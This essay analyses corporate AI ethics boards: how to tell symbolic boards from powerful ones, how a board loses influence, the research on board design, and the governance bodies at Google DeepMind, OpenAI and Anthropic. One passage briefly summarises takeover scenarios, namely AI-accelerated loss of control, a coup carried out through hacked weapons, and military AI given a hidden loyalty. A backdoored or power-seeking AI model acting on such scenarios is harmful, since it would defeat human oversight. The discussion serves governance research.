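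A company's silence about its ethics board may be weaker evidence that the board is symbolic than has been suggested. Suppose 100 companies advertise ethics boards, and half of the boards are symbolic. A journalist writes to all 100 to ask about them. Forty-five of the 50 companies with symbolic boards don't reply, but neither do 30 of the 50 with powerful boards, because their lawyers advise against replying. The chance that a silent company has a symbolic board is then 45 in 75, or 60 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the journalist wrote. If companies with powerful boards almost always replied, silence would be much stronger evidence.

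Detailed answers can mislead too, because a public relations department can write thoughtfully about a board that nobody obeys. So investigators should ask for records of specific decisions and check them with people involved.

### A board at a voice-cloning company

Suppose a company called Ostrey sells software that can imitate a person's voice. Its website says an ethics board reviews everything it releases. A journalist obtains the board's charter, its budget and a record of its decisions over the past year.

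Under the charter, no product may copy a voice without the speaker's consent, and every release needs the board's approval. These are specific rules with a clear ethical purpose, so the board seems to be a genuine ethics office with at least formal power. But the head of sales can exempt a product if the release is urgent, and the chief executive can dismiss any board member without giving a reason. The journalist still can't tell how often either of them has used these powers.

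The budget pays for two full-time reviewers, who together work about 3,200 hours a year. Outside experts tell the journalist that a careful check of how criminals could use a voice product for fraud takes about 100 hours. At that rate the reviewers could do 32 careful checks a year, but Ostrey's teams put forward 60 products and updates for release, so the board is under-resourced. The journalist could have inferred from a larger budget that the board was able to do the work, but not that anyone would listen to it.

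The record of decisions shows that the board reviewed 48 of these 60 products and updates. It approved 37 as they were, asked for changes to nine and refused two. Ostrey made all the changes and cancelled both refused products. The board is clearly not symbolic. If the journalist had seen only these 48 decisions, Ostrey would have looked like a model company.

The head of sales exempted the other 12, which brought in 70 per cent of the year's revenue from new products. The two products the board stopped would have earned very little. So Ostrey follows its principles when little money is at stake, but often avoids them when following them would be expensive. Its claim that the board reviews everything is false, and the company is ethics washing even though its board has power.

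None of the three documents would reveal a co-opted board. A former employee tells the journalist that a board member instructed staff to record fraud complaints as "technical queries" so that a regulator would not find them. The journalist learns this only because the employee had not signed an agreement banning criticism of the company, so questions about employees' freedom to speak are as important as questions about the board itself.

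### Does the "if and only if" hold?

The phrase "if and only if" means that every ethics office without power is merely symbolic and that every office with power is more than symbolic. Both claims are useful rules of thumb, but neither is always true.

A powerless board might still persuade people. Biddle and colleagues accept that an office that only puts up posters about social responsibility could lead some researchers to think about harms they would otherwise have ignored. They claim only that such an office is "merely performative" and that this is a common route to ethics washing, not that every organisation with a powerless office is engaged in it.

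That reply avoids accusing the organisation unfairly, but the claim about the office still fails. They defined a symbolic office as one that does not actually promote ethical values, and the posters did promote those values. They could define every powerless office as symbolic, but then power would no longer be evidence of whether an office does any good.

They could also say that the posters gave the office some power under their initial, broad definition, which is the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise do. But the stricter theory they adopt requires an office to be central, and nobody's work would stop if the posters came down.

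Axon's board, a more serious example, persuaded the company to change a product for police cars, but Axon's business carried on when most of the members resigned. If a board must be indispensable to have power, Axon's board had none, even though it was more than symbolic. Requiring only slight centrality would count Axon's board as powerful, along with almost any board that gets replies from its company. The test needs a threshold somewhere in between, and Biddle and colleagues do not provide one.

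Another weakness of the claim that powerful offices are never merely symbolic is that a board could meet all three conditions by helping the company avoid lawsuits, hide embarrassing documents and calm regulators. The company would depend on the board, but the board might do nothing for anyone else. Biddle and colleagues would probably answer that this is not a genuine ethics office, and that their first set of questions is meant to establish whether an office is genuine. That answer is fair, but it means that power counts in a board's favour only once an investigator has shown that the board uses it for ethical purposes.

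Even a genuine and powerful board can do harm by applying its values badly. Ostrey's board might block software that gives a stroke patient their old voice back, because the patient is too ill to sign the consent form. The board would not be symbolic, but it would leave the patient worse off. Biddle and colleagues avoid this problem by setting aside the question of whether a company's values are correct, but anyone who wants to know whether a board reduces harm has to ask that question too.

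A board's power is a clue to whether it is effective. Outsiders can have more confidence in a board that can refuse a profitable product, and sometimes does, than in one that can only advise. They still have to check what happened to the product and to the people it might have hurt.

### When a board loses influence

A board that passes the test today may fail it next year without any change to its charter. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" for a situation in which ethical oversight stays formally in place but has little practical effect on decisions. Frimpong thinks competition can bring this about:

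- Reviewers have less time for tests and discussion because the company releases products faster.
- Managers give a higher priority to growth and speed than to ethical concerns.
- Ethics staff can advise but can't delay a release or take a dispute to someone who can.
- Responsibility is so widely spread among engineers, lawyers and other teams that nobody has clear authority to act.
- The company keeps publishing principles and reports, which make the oversight look stronger than it is.

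Frimpong distinguishes this from ethics washing because a company's commitments may be sincere and its oversight may once have been effective. The distinction is clear if ethics washing depends on intentions. On the behavioural account, the two overlap, since a company that keeps advertising oversight after that oversight has stopped working is ethics washing even if nobody planned it. Some practitioners describe governance that their organisations could use as marketing, and an outsider often couldn't tell whether it started that way or became so under pressure.

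Frimpong used public documents (company policies, public statements, news reports and academic work) to compare the formal structures at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft with signs of their influence. At Google, the main evidence is the dismissal of the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and later cuts to ethics teams. At OpenAI, it is the departure of safety researchers and the leadership crisis of 2023. Frimpong argues that Meta's oversight tended to react to problems after release. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft but still concludes that its oversight was at risk.

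These cases make the idea plausible, but they don't show that competition caused the problems. Frimpong deliberately chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes about ethics or governance, and the study has no similar company under less pressure for comparison. New leaders, rapid growth or honest disagreement about a product's risks could have had the same effect. The treatment of Microsoft is a particular concern because a theory that counts both open conflict and its absence as support would be very hard to disprove. Frimpong acknowledges that one researcher did all the coding and that public documents reveal little about what happened in meetings, and presents the study as a way to develop a theory.

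The idea still helps investigators decide when to look. Frimpong argues that the real test of oversight comes when delay is expensive, and recommends minimum review periods, the power to pause a release and protected time for unresolved objections. An outsider could check whether a company follows such rules when a competitor is about to launch a similar product.

Suppose that a rival of Ostrey releases a better voice model, and the following year Ostrey's exemptions rise from 12 to 30, again out of 60 products and updates. The board's charter, budget and membership stay the same, so a journalist who looked only at these would see no change. The increase in exemptions would suggest that the board is losing influence, although the journalist would need to check that the extra 18 were not trivial updates. To find out whether the rival's release caused the increase, a researcher could compare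 Ostrey with similar companies that had no new competitor that year.

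## Where does the literature stop short of showing how a board would reduce risk?

Writers on AI ethics boards have explained what boards are for and how some of them failed, but nobody has shown that a particular design makes an AI company less dangerous. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues reported finding little work on how to design a board and none on how particular design choices could reduce societal risk. They were broadly right, although "none" was slightly too strong, and later work has partly filled both gaps.

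The preprint states that nobody had discussed how a board's design could help to reduce "risks from AI", which the journal version narrows to "societal risks from AI". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because business writers had already discussed how a committee could protect a company from risk.

### Testing the claim

Two works belong in the test although neither is mainly about ethics boards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about powerful AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) is about companies that develop the most capable general models. It covers auditors who independently check such a company's controls and report to its directors.

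| Work | Treats board design? | Names a harm to reduce? | Considers rare catastrophes? | Addresses frontier AI companies? | Measures an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Yes | Yes, such as discrimination | No | No | No |
| Jordan | Yes | Yes, to people, animals, nature and national security | Yes | No | No |
| Tiell | Briefly | Yes, unfair treatment | No | No | No |
| Morley and colleagues | Yes | Only in general terms | No | No | No |
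| Bernstein and colleagues | Yes, for research funding | Yes, any risk to society | Not specifically | No | Partly, from researchers' accounts |
| Schuett and colleagues | Yes | Yes, mainly threats to life and physical integrity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hadley and colleagues | Yes | Only in general terms | No | No | No |
| *Minimum Viable Ethics* | No, it studies staff | Yes, several | No | Not specifically | Partly, from staff's accounts |
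| Biddle and colleagues | Partly | Depends on the company's stated values | No | Not specifically | No |
| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | Briefly | Yes, loss of control and seizure of power | Yes | Yes | No |
| *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* | No, it designs an audit function | Yes, such as misuse of AI for weapons | Yes | Yes | No |

Schuett and colleagues were a little unfair in writing that Accenture discussed "only a handful of design considerations". Its road map contains 20 questions, and the text covers details such as whether some members can override a vote and whether a minority can publish a dissenting report. But "little work" is still a fair description of the earlier literature on design, because Accenture mostly leaves the questions for each company to answer and deliberately recommends no particular form of committee.

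Accenture also gives reasons for choosing one design over another. For example, it argues that a member from outside the organisation can speak without pressure from managers, and that a rule against retaliation makes members more willing to object. But a company cannot tell from these arguments how much harm either choice would prevent.

Jordan's work is the strongest counterexample to the claim that nobody had connected design to societal risk, because Jordan argues that particular design choices affect how well risk is controlled. Jordan's risk groups include catastrophes, and the most dangerous projects get the closest review. Jordan also describes how bad design has undermined older committees. Researchers sometimes deliberately evade a committee that lacks money, investigative powers or a proper way to appeal. A committee packed with like-minded members thinks narrowly, and one under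 a weak agency can't enforce its decisions.

Jordan does not estimate how many dangerous projects a well-designed committee would stop. The design also relies on a national committee that Congress would have to authorise, and a company setting up its own board can't provide one.

Even a well-structured AI ethics board could reassure people without making them safer, as an example in Jordan's report shows. An international body accredits laboratories that experiment on animals. Researchers have questioned whether accreditation improves the animals' care, yet Jordan thinks the system has calmed some of the public's concern.

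### Has later work narrowed the gaps?

A company setting up a board today has much more evidence about design than it would have had in 2023. Hadley and colleagues have described real boards, Biddle and colleagues have explained what might give a board power, and Yoshino and Lemos have listed conditions for outside oversight of AI companies.

Researchers have made less progress on showing whether any of these designs reduces risk. *Minimum Viable Ethics* comes closest to measuring an outcome, but it relies on interviews with ethics staff about their influence on products, and changing a product does not always make it safer.

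*AI Behind Closed Doors* makes the clearest connection between a board and the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. In one of its scenarios, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research until nobody can control the results. In another, someone with access to a powerful system uses it to stage a coup, perhaps by hacking automated weapons or giving military AI a hidden loyalty. The proposed remedies include a board with the final say over internal use of AI. But the case for such a board rests on scenarios and comparisons with other industries, since nobody has tested one.

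Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies in which 12 companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

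These scores measure how complete the promises are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its policy describes, so a higher score need not mean less harm. The scores still show which promises a board at one of these companies could work with.

### What an argument for risk reduction needs

An ethics board prevents a harmful decision only if four things happen.

1. **The board reviews the decision.** A board that examines only product releases could miss the internal uses that concern *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Some other industries face controls at this earlier stage. An American chemical company that wants to test-market a new substance must show the Environmental Protection Agency that it will not pose an unreasonable risk. The company must then keep to the quantity and the number of people it declared.
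2. **The facts reach the board.** Schuett and colleagues warn that a company could withhold information, send it late or bury it in long documents. It might do so unintentionally. They recommend checking important facts against several sources, since managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative.
3. **The board sees the danger.** Members need expertise, and they also need to know how much risk is too much. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for defining this, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.
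4. **The company complies.** Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

Studies offer some evidence about individual steps. The Stanford panel raised new ethical issues in most of the smaller projects it reviewed, which suggests outsiders can notice dangers a team has missed. Meta has apparently obeyed all its board's binding rulings on posts. But the evidence comes from different institutions with different problems, and nobody has followed a set of risky decisions through all four steps at one AI company.

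### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a group of AI companies would make 1,000 equally harmful decisions if they had no ethics boards. Each company then sets up an advisory board. The boards review 800 of the decisions, get the important facts about 480 of those, and see the danger in 240. The companies follow the boards' advice in 60 of those cases. The boards therefore avert 6 per cent of the harmful decisions.

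Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the same result: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.06. Each chance assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so 0.5, for instance, is the chance that a board sees the danger once it has the facts.

| Type of board | Reviews the decision | Gets the facts | Sees the danger | Company complies | Harmful decisions averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6% |
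| Binding | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 21.6% |
| Binding, with poorer access to facts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.8% |

If the companies commit to obeying the boards, compliance rises to 0.9 and the boards avert 21.6 per cent of the harmful decisions. But managers may be less open with people who can stop their products. If the boards' chance of getting the facts falls to 0.3, they avert only 10.8 per cent, which is half as many but still more than the advisory boards avert. A company that wants a powerful board therefore also has to protect the board's access to information.

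By the same calculation, the advisory boards would avert 24 per cent of the harmful decisions if companies always followed their advice, compared with 7.5 per cent if the boards reviewed every decision.

### When other teams relax

A board can also affect decisions before it reviews them. Schuett and colleagues point out that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. This would be especially dangerous if the board only had time for a quick check.

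Suppose that engineers and safety testers at the companies with advisory boards become less careful, and the number of harmful proposals rises by 10 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,100. The boards still avert 6 per cent of them, or 66. The companies go ahead with the other 1,034, so total harm is 3.4 per cent higher than it would have been without boards.

In general, a board that prevents a share *a* of harmful decisions does more harm than good if harmful proposals rise by more than *a* / (1 − *a*). This limit is about 6.4 per cent for the advisory boards and nearly 28 per cent for the binding boards with good access to facts. Weak boards therefore do net harm at lower levels of complacency among their colleagues.

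The effect could also go the other way. Accenture expects a team to think harder about its project when it has to explain it to a committee. If the extra thought reduced the number of harmful proposals by 10 per cent, the advisory boards would avert 54 of the remaining 900, and total harm would be 15.4 per cent lower than without boards. Most of the improvement would come from the teams' own caution. A board's effect on how careful other people are could thus matter more than its decisions, but there seems to be no study that measures this effect at AI companies.

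Schuett and colleagues think clear expectations and the right incentives could stop teams from relaxing. For example, a company could hold a product team responsible for a danger it missed even if the board had approved the product. They also argue that an extra layer of defence is generally desirable against catastrophic risks, which is true if the other layers stay as strong as they were.

The example leaves out that some decisions are far more harmful than others. If 999 of the 1,000 decisions would each kill one person and the last would kill 10,000, the binding boards could avert 216 of the smaller harms, miss the largest, and save only about 2 per cent of the lives at stake. The example also leaves out that a company may resist a board most strongly when the dangerous product is its most valuable one.

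Boards also sometimes stop products that would have done more good than harm. A complete argument would subtract those lost benefits from the harm the board prevents. A board that rejected everything would prevent every harmful decision it reviewed, as long as the company complied, but it would be a poor board because it would also block beneficial products.

### Why the literature stopped here

Early writers had other questions to answer, and many wanted to work out what principles such as justice and transparency require in practice. Jordan (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2021) asked where a review board's authority could come from, and who would take the risk of setting one up first. These were sensible places to start, since a board that nobody obeys, or that doesn't know what its principles mean, is unlikely to prevent much harm. Jordan regarded reducing the probability or magnitude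 of harm as the aim of existing review boards, but the article was about their authority to do it.

Companies have also given researchers little to study. Jordan noted that few organisations had set up AI review boards publicly or transparently. Hadley and colleagues could not name the boards they studied because they had promised privacy. Most of the organisations with written rules on AI kept them internal, although government interviewees described efforts to publish theirs.

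This has begun to change for frontier companies. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own policy. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give their policies to its AI Office. Researchers can now compare more of what companies promise, but the policies don't show what a board recommended or whether the chief executive agreed.

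Even a company that disclosed everything would find it hard to prove that its board had prevented a disaster. Hadley and colleagues call this the "invisibility of preventative success". If 20 companies each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that none of them caused one over ten years. If good ethics boards halved each company's annual risk, that figure would rise to about 90 per cent. A clean record is the most likely outcome in both cases, so researchers couldn't tell from it whether the boards had worked.

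More frequent harms are easier to count. If a lending model treats thousands of applicants unfairly, researchers can compare the results before and after a board gets involved, though they would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new law or a better model. Having many boards to compare doesn't guarantee an answer either. Jordan counted 11,913 research ethics committees on an American government register in September 2019, but it is still unclear how to tell whether such committees are effective.

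### Boards with other purposes

A board can be worth having even if it does not reduce risk. Accenture expects that some organisations will want their committees mainly to promote good outcomes for society. Schuett and colleagues agree in the journal version of their paper that this function deserves study, but they do not cover it. For example, a bank's ethics board might insist that everyone who is refused a loan gets an explanation they can understand. This may not prevent any injury, but it treats applicants with respect and lets them challenge mistakes.

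Many boards have purposes other than reducing risk, which is a good defence of them and of the research that studied them with those purposes in mind. The defence does not help a frontier AI company that cites its ethics board as a reason to trust it with dangerous models, because the company is making a claim about risk. A board with another purpose can also increase risk if staff mistake it for a safety check. For example, if a company sets up a board to improve its explanations to customers, its engineers may assume that the board is also looking for ways criminals could misuse the model.

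## What has been proposed for boards meant to reduce risk, and has it been tried?

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett and colleagues, is still the most detailed proposal for a board meant to protect society. It discusses how to choose a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Frontier AI companies have tried parts of the proposal. OpenAI has a committee that can hold back a model, and Anthropic has a trust that can elect most of the company's directors. But outsiders know of hardly any dangerous decisions that such bodies have changed.

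### Responsibilities

The preprint suggests that a board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret the company's ethical principles, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important points at which to prevent harm. A board could recommend a staged release, in which the company releases a smaller model first and larger ones only if it sees no serious misuse. It could also advise the company to keep the model on its own servers, so that the company can vet customers and cut off dangerous ones. The board could also review research papers before publication, since some findings would help an attacker.

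Other risks start with earlier decisions, such as working with an army or taking money from investors who care mainly about profit. A board that advises the directors can question these decisions before anyone builds a model. But the board then depends on the directors to take risk seriously and understand it well enough to act.

In a risk assessment, the board could look for dangers missing from the company's list, challenge its estimates or try to get past a model's safety filter. The board could also review the company's whole risk management system, which would be most useful at a company without internal auditors, where otherwise nobody might be looking for the system's weaknesses. But Schuett and colleagues think that most members of an ethics board would lack the expertise for such a review, and that a part-time board might lack the time.

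The last job on the list, and the most delicate, is to take confidential reports from whistleblowers. If an engineer found a severe flaw in a model and the head of research threatened to fire them for talking about it, the engineer could tell the ethics board in confidence, and the board could take the matter to the directors. This would be safer than going to a newspaper if a description of the flaw would help criminals. Schuett and colleagues call the idea very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. For instance, a board member who let the engineer's name slip would probably discourage future whistleblowers.

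The journal version replaces this list with five responsibilities that existing boards have. It keeps advice, oversight of development and release, and the interpretation of principles. It adds taking measures against extreme risks and selecting members of the board of directors, and puts further ideas in an appendix. The new list is more realistic, since at least one company has tried each item. It also gives less prominence to risk assessment, which may do the most to help a board recognise a danger.

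OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 was one reason for adding the selection of directors. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after employees threatened to leave, and most of those who had dismissed him lost their seats. The journal version treats this as a sign of how important it is to choose the right directors. The crisis also shows a limit of that idea, because the directors had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, but couldn't run the company without its staff. An ethics board with braver directors might only run into the same dependence on staff sooner.

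### Legal structure

The main trade-off is between independence, which favours an external board, and access to information, which favours an internal one. An internal group is also easy to close. Twitter effectively closed its ethical AI team in 2022 by firing several of its members.

An external board could work for several companies, which would let it build expertise and spread its costs. Meta's Oversight Board has found this hard to arrange. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would reduce their power.

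They also suggest ways to ease the trade-off. Some board members could attend meetings of the research teams or the directors, and the company's safety engineers could explain test results to the board. The board would learn more this way but would be somewhat less independent of the people it judges. A large board could also have a permanent committee for releases. Small groups decide faster, but every extra committee makes the organisation more complicated.

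### Membership

Google's council showed how much damage the first appointments can do. The journal version therefore recommends that someone with enough time and expertise, often a special committee, choose the first members. After that, the board should choose its own new members, since a company that controls later appointments can gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and should never be based on the member's decisions.

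The boards in the study had between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can handle more cases, but its members find it harder to agree. On a small board, one member's conflict of interest matters more. Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise. The chief executive is more likely to listen to senior people, which is especially useful if the board can only advise. However, senior people are also the hardest to recruit.

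Board members may also have little time. They could work full-time, 15 to 20 hours a week, or only an hour or two. Suppose the tests of a new model produce 600 pages of results four weeks before the planned release. A member who works two hours a week has 48 seconds for each page, while one who works 20 hours a week has eight minutes and is much more likely to notice a problem. But the member who works longer hours also needs a salary, so they have more to lose if the company stops paying.

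### Decision-making

Schuett and colleagues expect almost every board to vote, and they warn that rules that seem like formalities can determine whether a board reduces risk. If the required majority is too high, the board may be unable to act. If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board may miss an emergency.

The effect of a voting rule depends on what happens if the vote fails. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of a board's nine members independently has a 60 per cent chance of realising this.

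| Rule | Chance that the board stops the release |
|---|---|
| Five votes stop the release | 73% |
| Six votes stop the release | 48% |
| The release needs six votes in favour | 90% |

The second and third rules both require a two-thirds majority, but the second lets the dangerous model through about half the time and the third about one time in ten. Real members influence one another, so the percentages would differ, but the rules would rank in the same order. However, the third rule would also block more safe models.

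A board with binding powers would probably prevent more harm than one without them, but fewer companies would agree to it. Schuett and colleagues do not say how much power a company should be willing to give up, or how an advisory board could persuade the company to give up more.

### Resources

A board may need anything from almost no money to tens of millions of dollars. According to the journal version, the only plausible funders are the company and philanthropists. A company that pays the board directly can use the money to pressure it, so an indirect arrangement that provides funds for several years is better. Meta's reported cuts suggest that such an arrangement can delay that pressure without removing it.

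A board with money could also hire a law firm to check whether the company follows a safety standard, an audit firm to examine a model, or academics to attack the model in search of flaws. If the company has already hired the same people, the board would pay a high price for a second check that may add little.

The journal version describes the company's internal auditors and outside assurance firms as the most objective sources of information. It also recommends good relationships with a few trusted employees, who could tell a board things that never reach an official report. Those relationships take time to build, which is another difficulty for members with two hours a week.

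### How strong is the case for the proposal?

Schuett and colleagues think no single form suits every company, and that most ethics boards support or duplicate work that another part of the company could do. They defend a board as an added layer of defence against very serious harm, though this extra layer would be wasteful if little were at stake. In the journal version, they add that much of a board's value depends on its members' willingness and ability to pursue its mission, and that a powerful board would need oversight of its own, perhaps from a central body that watched several boards.

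The study lists the options, finds examples and reasons about the likely effects. This is a sensible way to begin, and many of the arguments need little evidence. For example, a board that meets twice a year can't review a model that the company releases between meetings. But the study does not measure whether any option reduced harm, and most of its conclusions are that an option would help if other conditions are also met. A company that could afford either full-time members or outside auditors would not learn from it which to choose.

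The paper also relies on its examples more than they justify. The failures at Google and Axon show what can go wrong, but there was no comparable case of a board preventing a disaster. The journal version, for example, calls the design of Anthropic's trust "highly commendable", although the trust was new and had little record to judge.

### Three frontier companies

By late 2026, three of the leading AI companies had bodies that resemble parts of the proposal:

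| Body | Members | Main power | Is it an ethics board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and AGI Safety Council | Employees | Recommend whether and how a project should go ahead | Yes, both are internal boards |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Halt a release | No, it is a committee of directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | People from outside the company | Elect and remove a majority of the directors | Yes, on the broad definition, but it does not review products |

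Anthropic's trust comes closer than most ethics boards to the function that Schuett and colleagues proposed for them, which is to advise and monitor the directors. But most people would expect an ethics board to look at the company's products.

The trade-off between independence and information also applies here. Google DeepMind's councils are closest to the engineers but have the least independence, while Anthropic's trustees have the most and are furthest from any particular release.

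### Google DeepMind's councils

The Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether Google DeepMind should continue developing a model or release it, and on what conditions. The AGI Safety Council works with that council on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

In April 2025, the company said that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its senior director of responsibility, Helen King, co-chaired the first council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led the second. People in such positions can get almost any information they ask for, and other managers will listen to them. They also help run the company whose products they judge, so their councils may find it hard to oppose a release the company badly wants.

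The clearest known case involves an earlier body, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee. According to Schuett and colleagues, it had a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but they do not say what the committee changed. The current councils' recommendations are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell how often the company rejects them.

### OpenAI's committee

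OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, Altman left and the committee became independent of management. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major models, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns.

In late 2025, the committee had four members. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. With a chair who understands the technology, the committee can ask better questions about the tests, but it still relies heavily on briefings from the managers whose model it is judging.

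The committee has some legal backing. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to change its corporate structure after it made certain commitments. Under these, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. Kolter, its chair, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The commitments, which apply only to OpenAI, make the committee harder to abolish than Google's council was.

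On paper, this is the strongest power over releases at any of the three companies. Outsiders don't know how the committee uses it. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until certain safeguards were in place, but would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's dangers could help people exploit them, but OpenAI could safely publish the number of releases the committee has delayed.

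### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one share of a special class. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It gives the trust no money and no vote on other shareholder matters. The trust did not start with this majority. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the number of seats it elects would grow over time.

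The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). They have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). So they could not order Anthropic to hold back a model they thought was too dangerous. They would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and replacing a director could take longer than releasing a model.

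Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can also block important decisions. Both accounts may be right if the veto covers only a few changes to the company's structure. For instance, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, nobody could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent.

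Four of the trust's five seats had occupants in late October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

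Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four became known for work in that field. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a fair description of the current members, though trustees can consult experts, and choosing good directors also takes other skills.

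The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a trustee who might want to work for a company has a reason not to annoy its managers. A waiting period of a year or two before taking such a job would reduce this conflict of interest.

The trust's known decisions are mostly appointments. In April 2026, for example, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trust can also speak in public, and Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trustees.

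The trust can lose its majority on the board by leaving a seat empty. loops found that in early October the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors but had left one of those seats empty. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote. The directors may not split this way, and the trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

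### Can shareholders override the trust?

One of critics' two complaints about the trust is that its governing agreement was secret. Yoshino and Lemos of Meta's Oversight Board had made this objection before Bilanz raised it on 22 October. It now looks out of date, because four days later Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the trust agreement among them. But the agreement was secret for about three years, while Anthropic asked the public to trust the arrangement.

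The second complaint is that shareholders can override the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement.

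The S-1 changes who has the votes. It gives the seven founders joint ownership of a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees get a separate class of shares with a vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

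If so, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from the people who run the company. Investors who wanted faster releases could not remove the trust's powers by themselves. But if the founders wanted to release a model and the trust's directors opposed it, the founders would need only the staff's support to remove those powers. Many employees would presumably take the danger seriously, but they may also own shares that would gain value from the release.

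Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share ends once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no such condition, so the trust may matter more in 20 years than it does now.

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". It says the trust is arranged to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. On the possibility that the trust's share goes away, Anthropic says in its S-1 that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

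Flexibility is a reasonable aim, since a badly designed trust with permanent powers could do harm that nobody could correct. But a failsafe that can correct the trust's mistakes can also be used to overrule it when it has correctly stopped something profitable. A high voting threshold makes that harder but does not rule it out.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried another way to make oversight both independent and informed, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic gave this role to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in October 2026, and OpenAI made similar arrangements in November. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to have such evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants its other proposals for pacing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

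An ethics board could gain a lot from evaluators who can see the company's internal data. Suppose managers tell the board that AI has made the company's research 10 per cent faster, but an evaluator finds that it is 50 per cent faster. Dangerous abilities may then arrive much earlier than the board expected, and the board could ask for better safeguards before the next model is ready.

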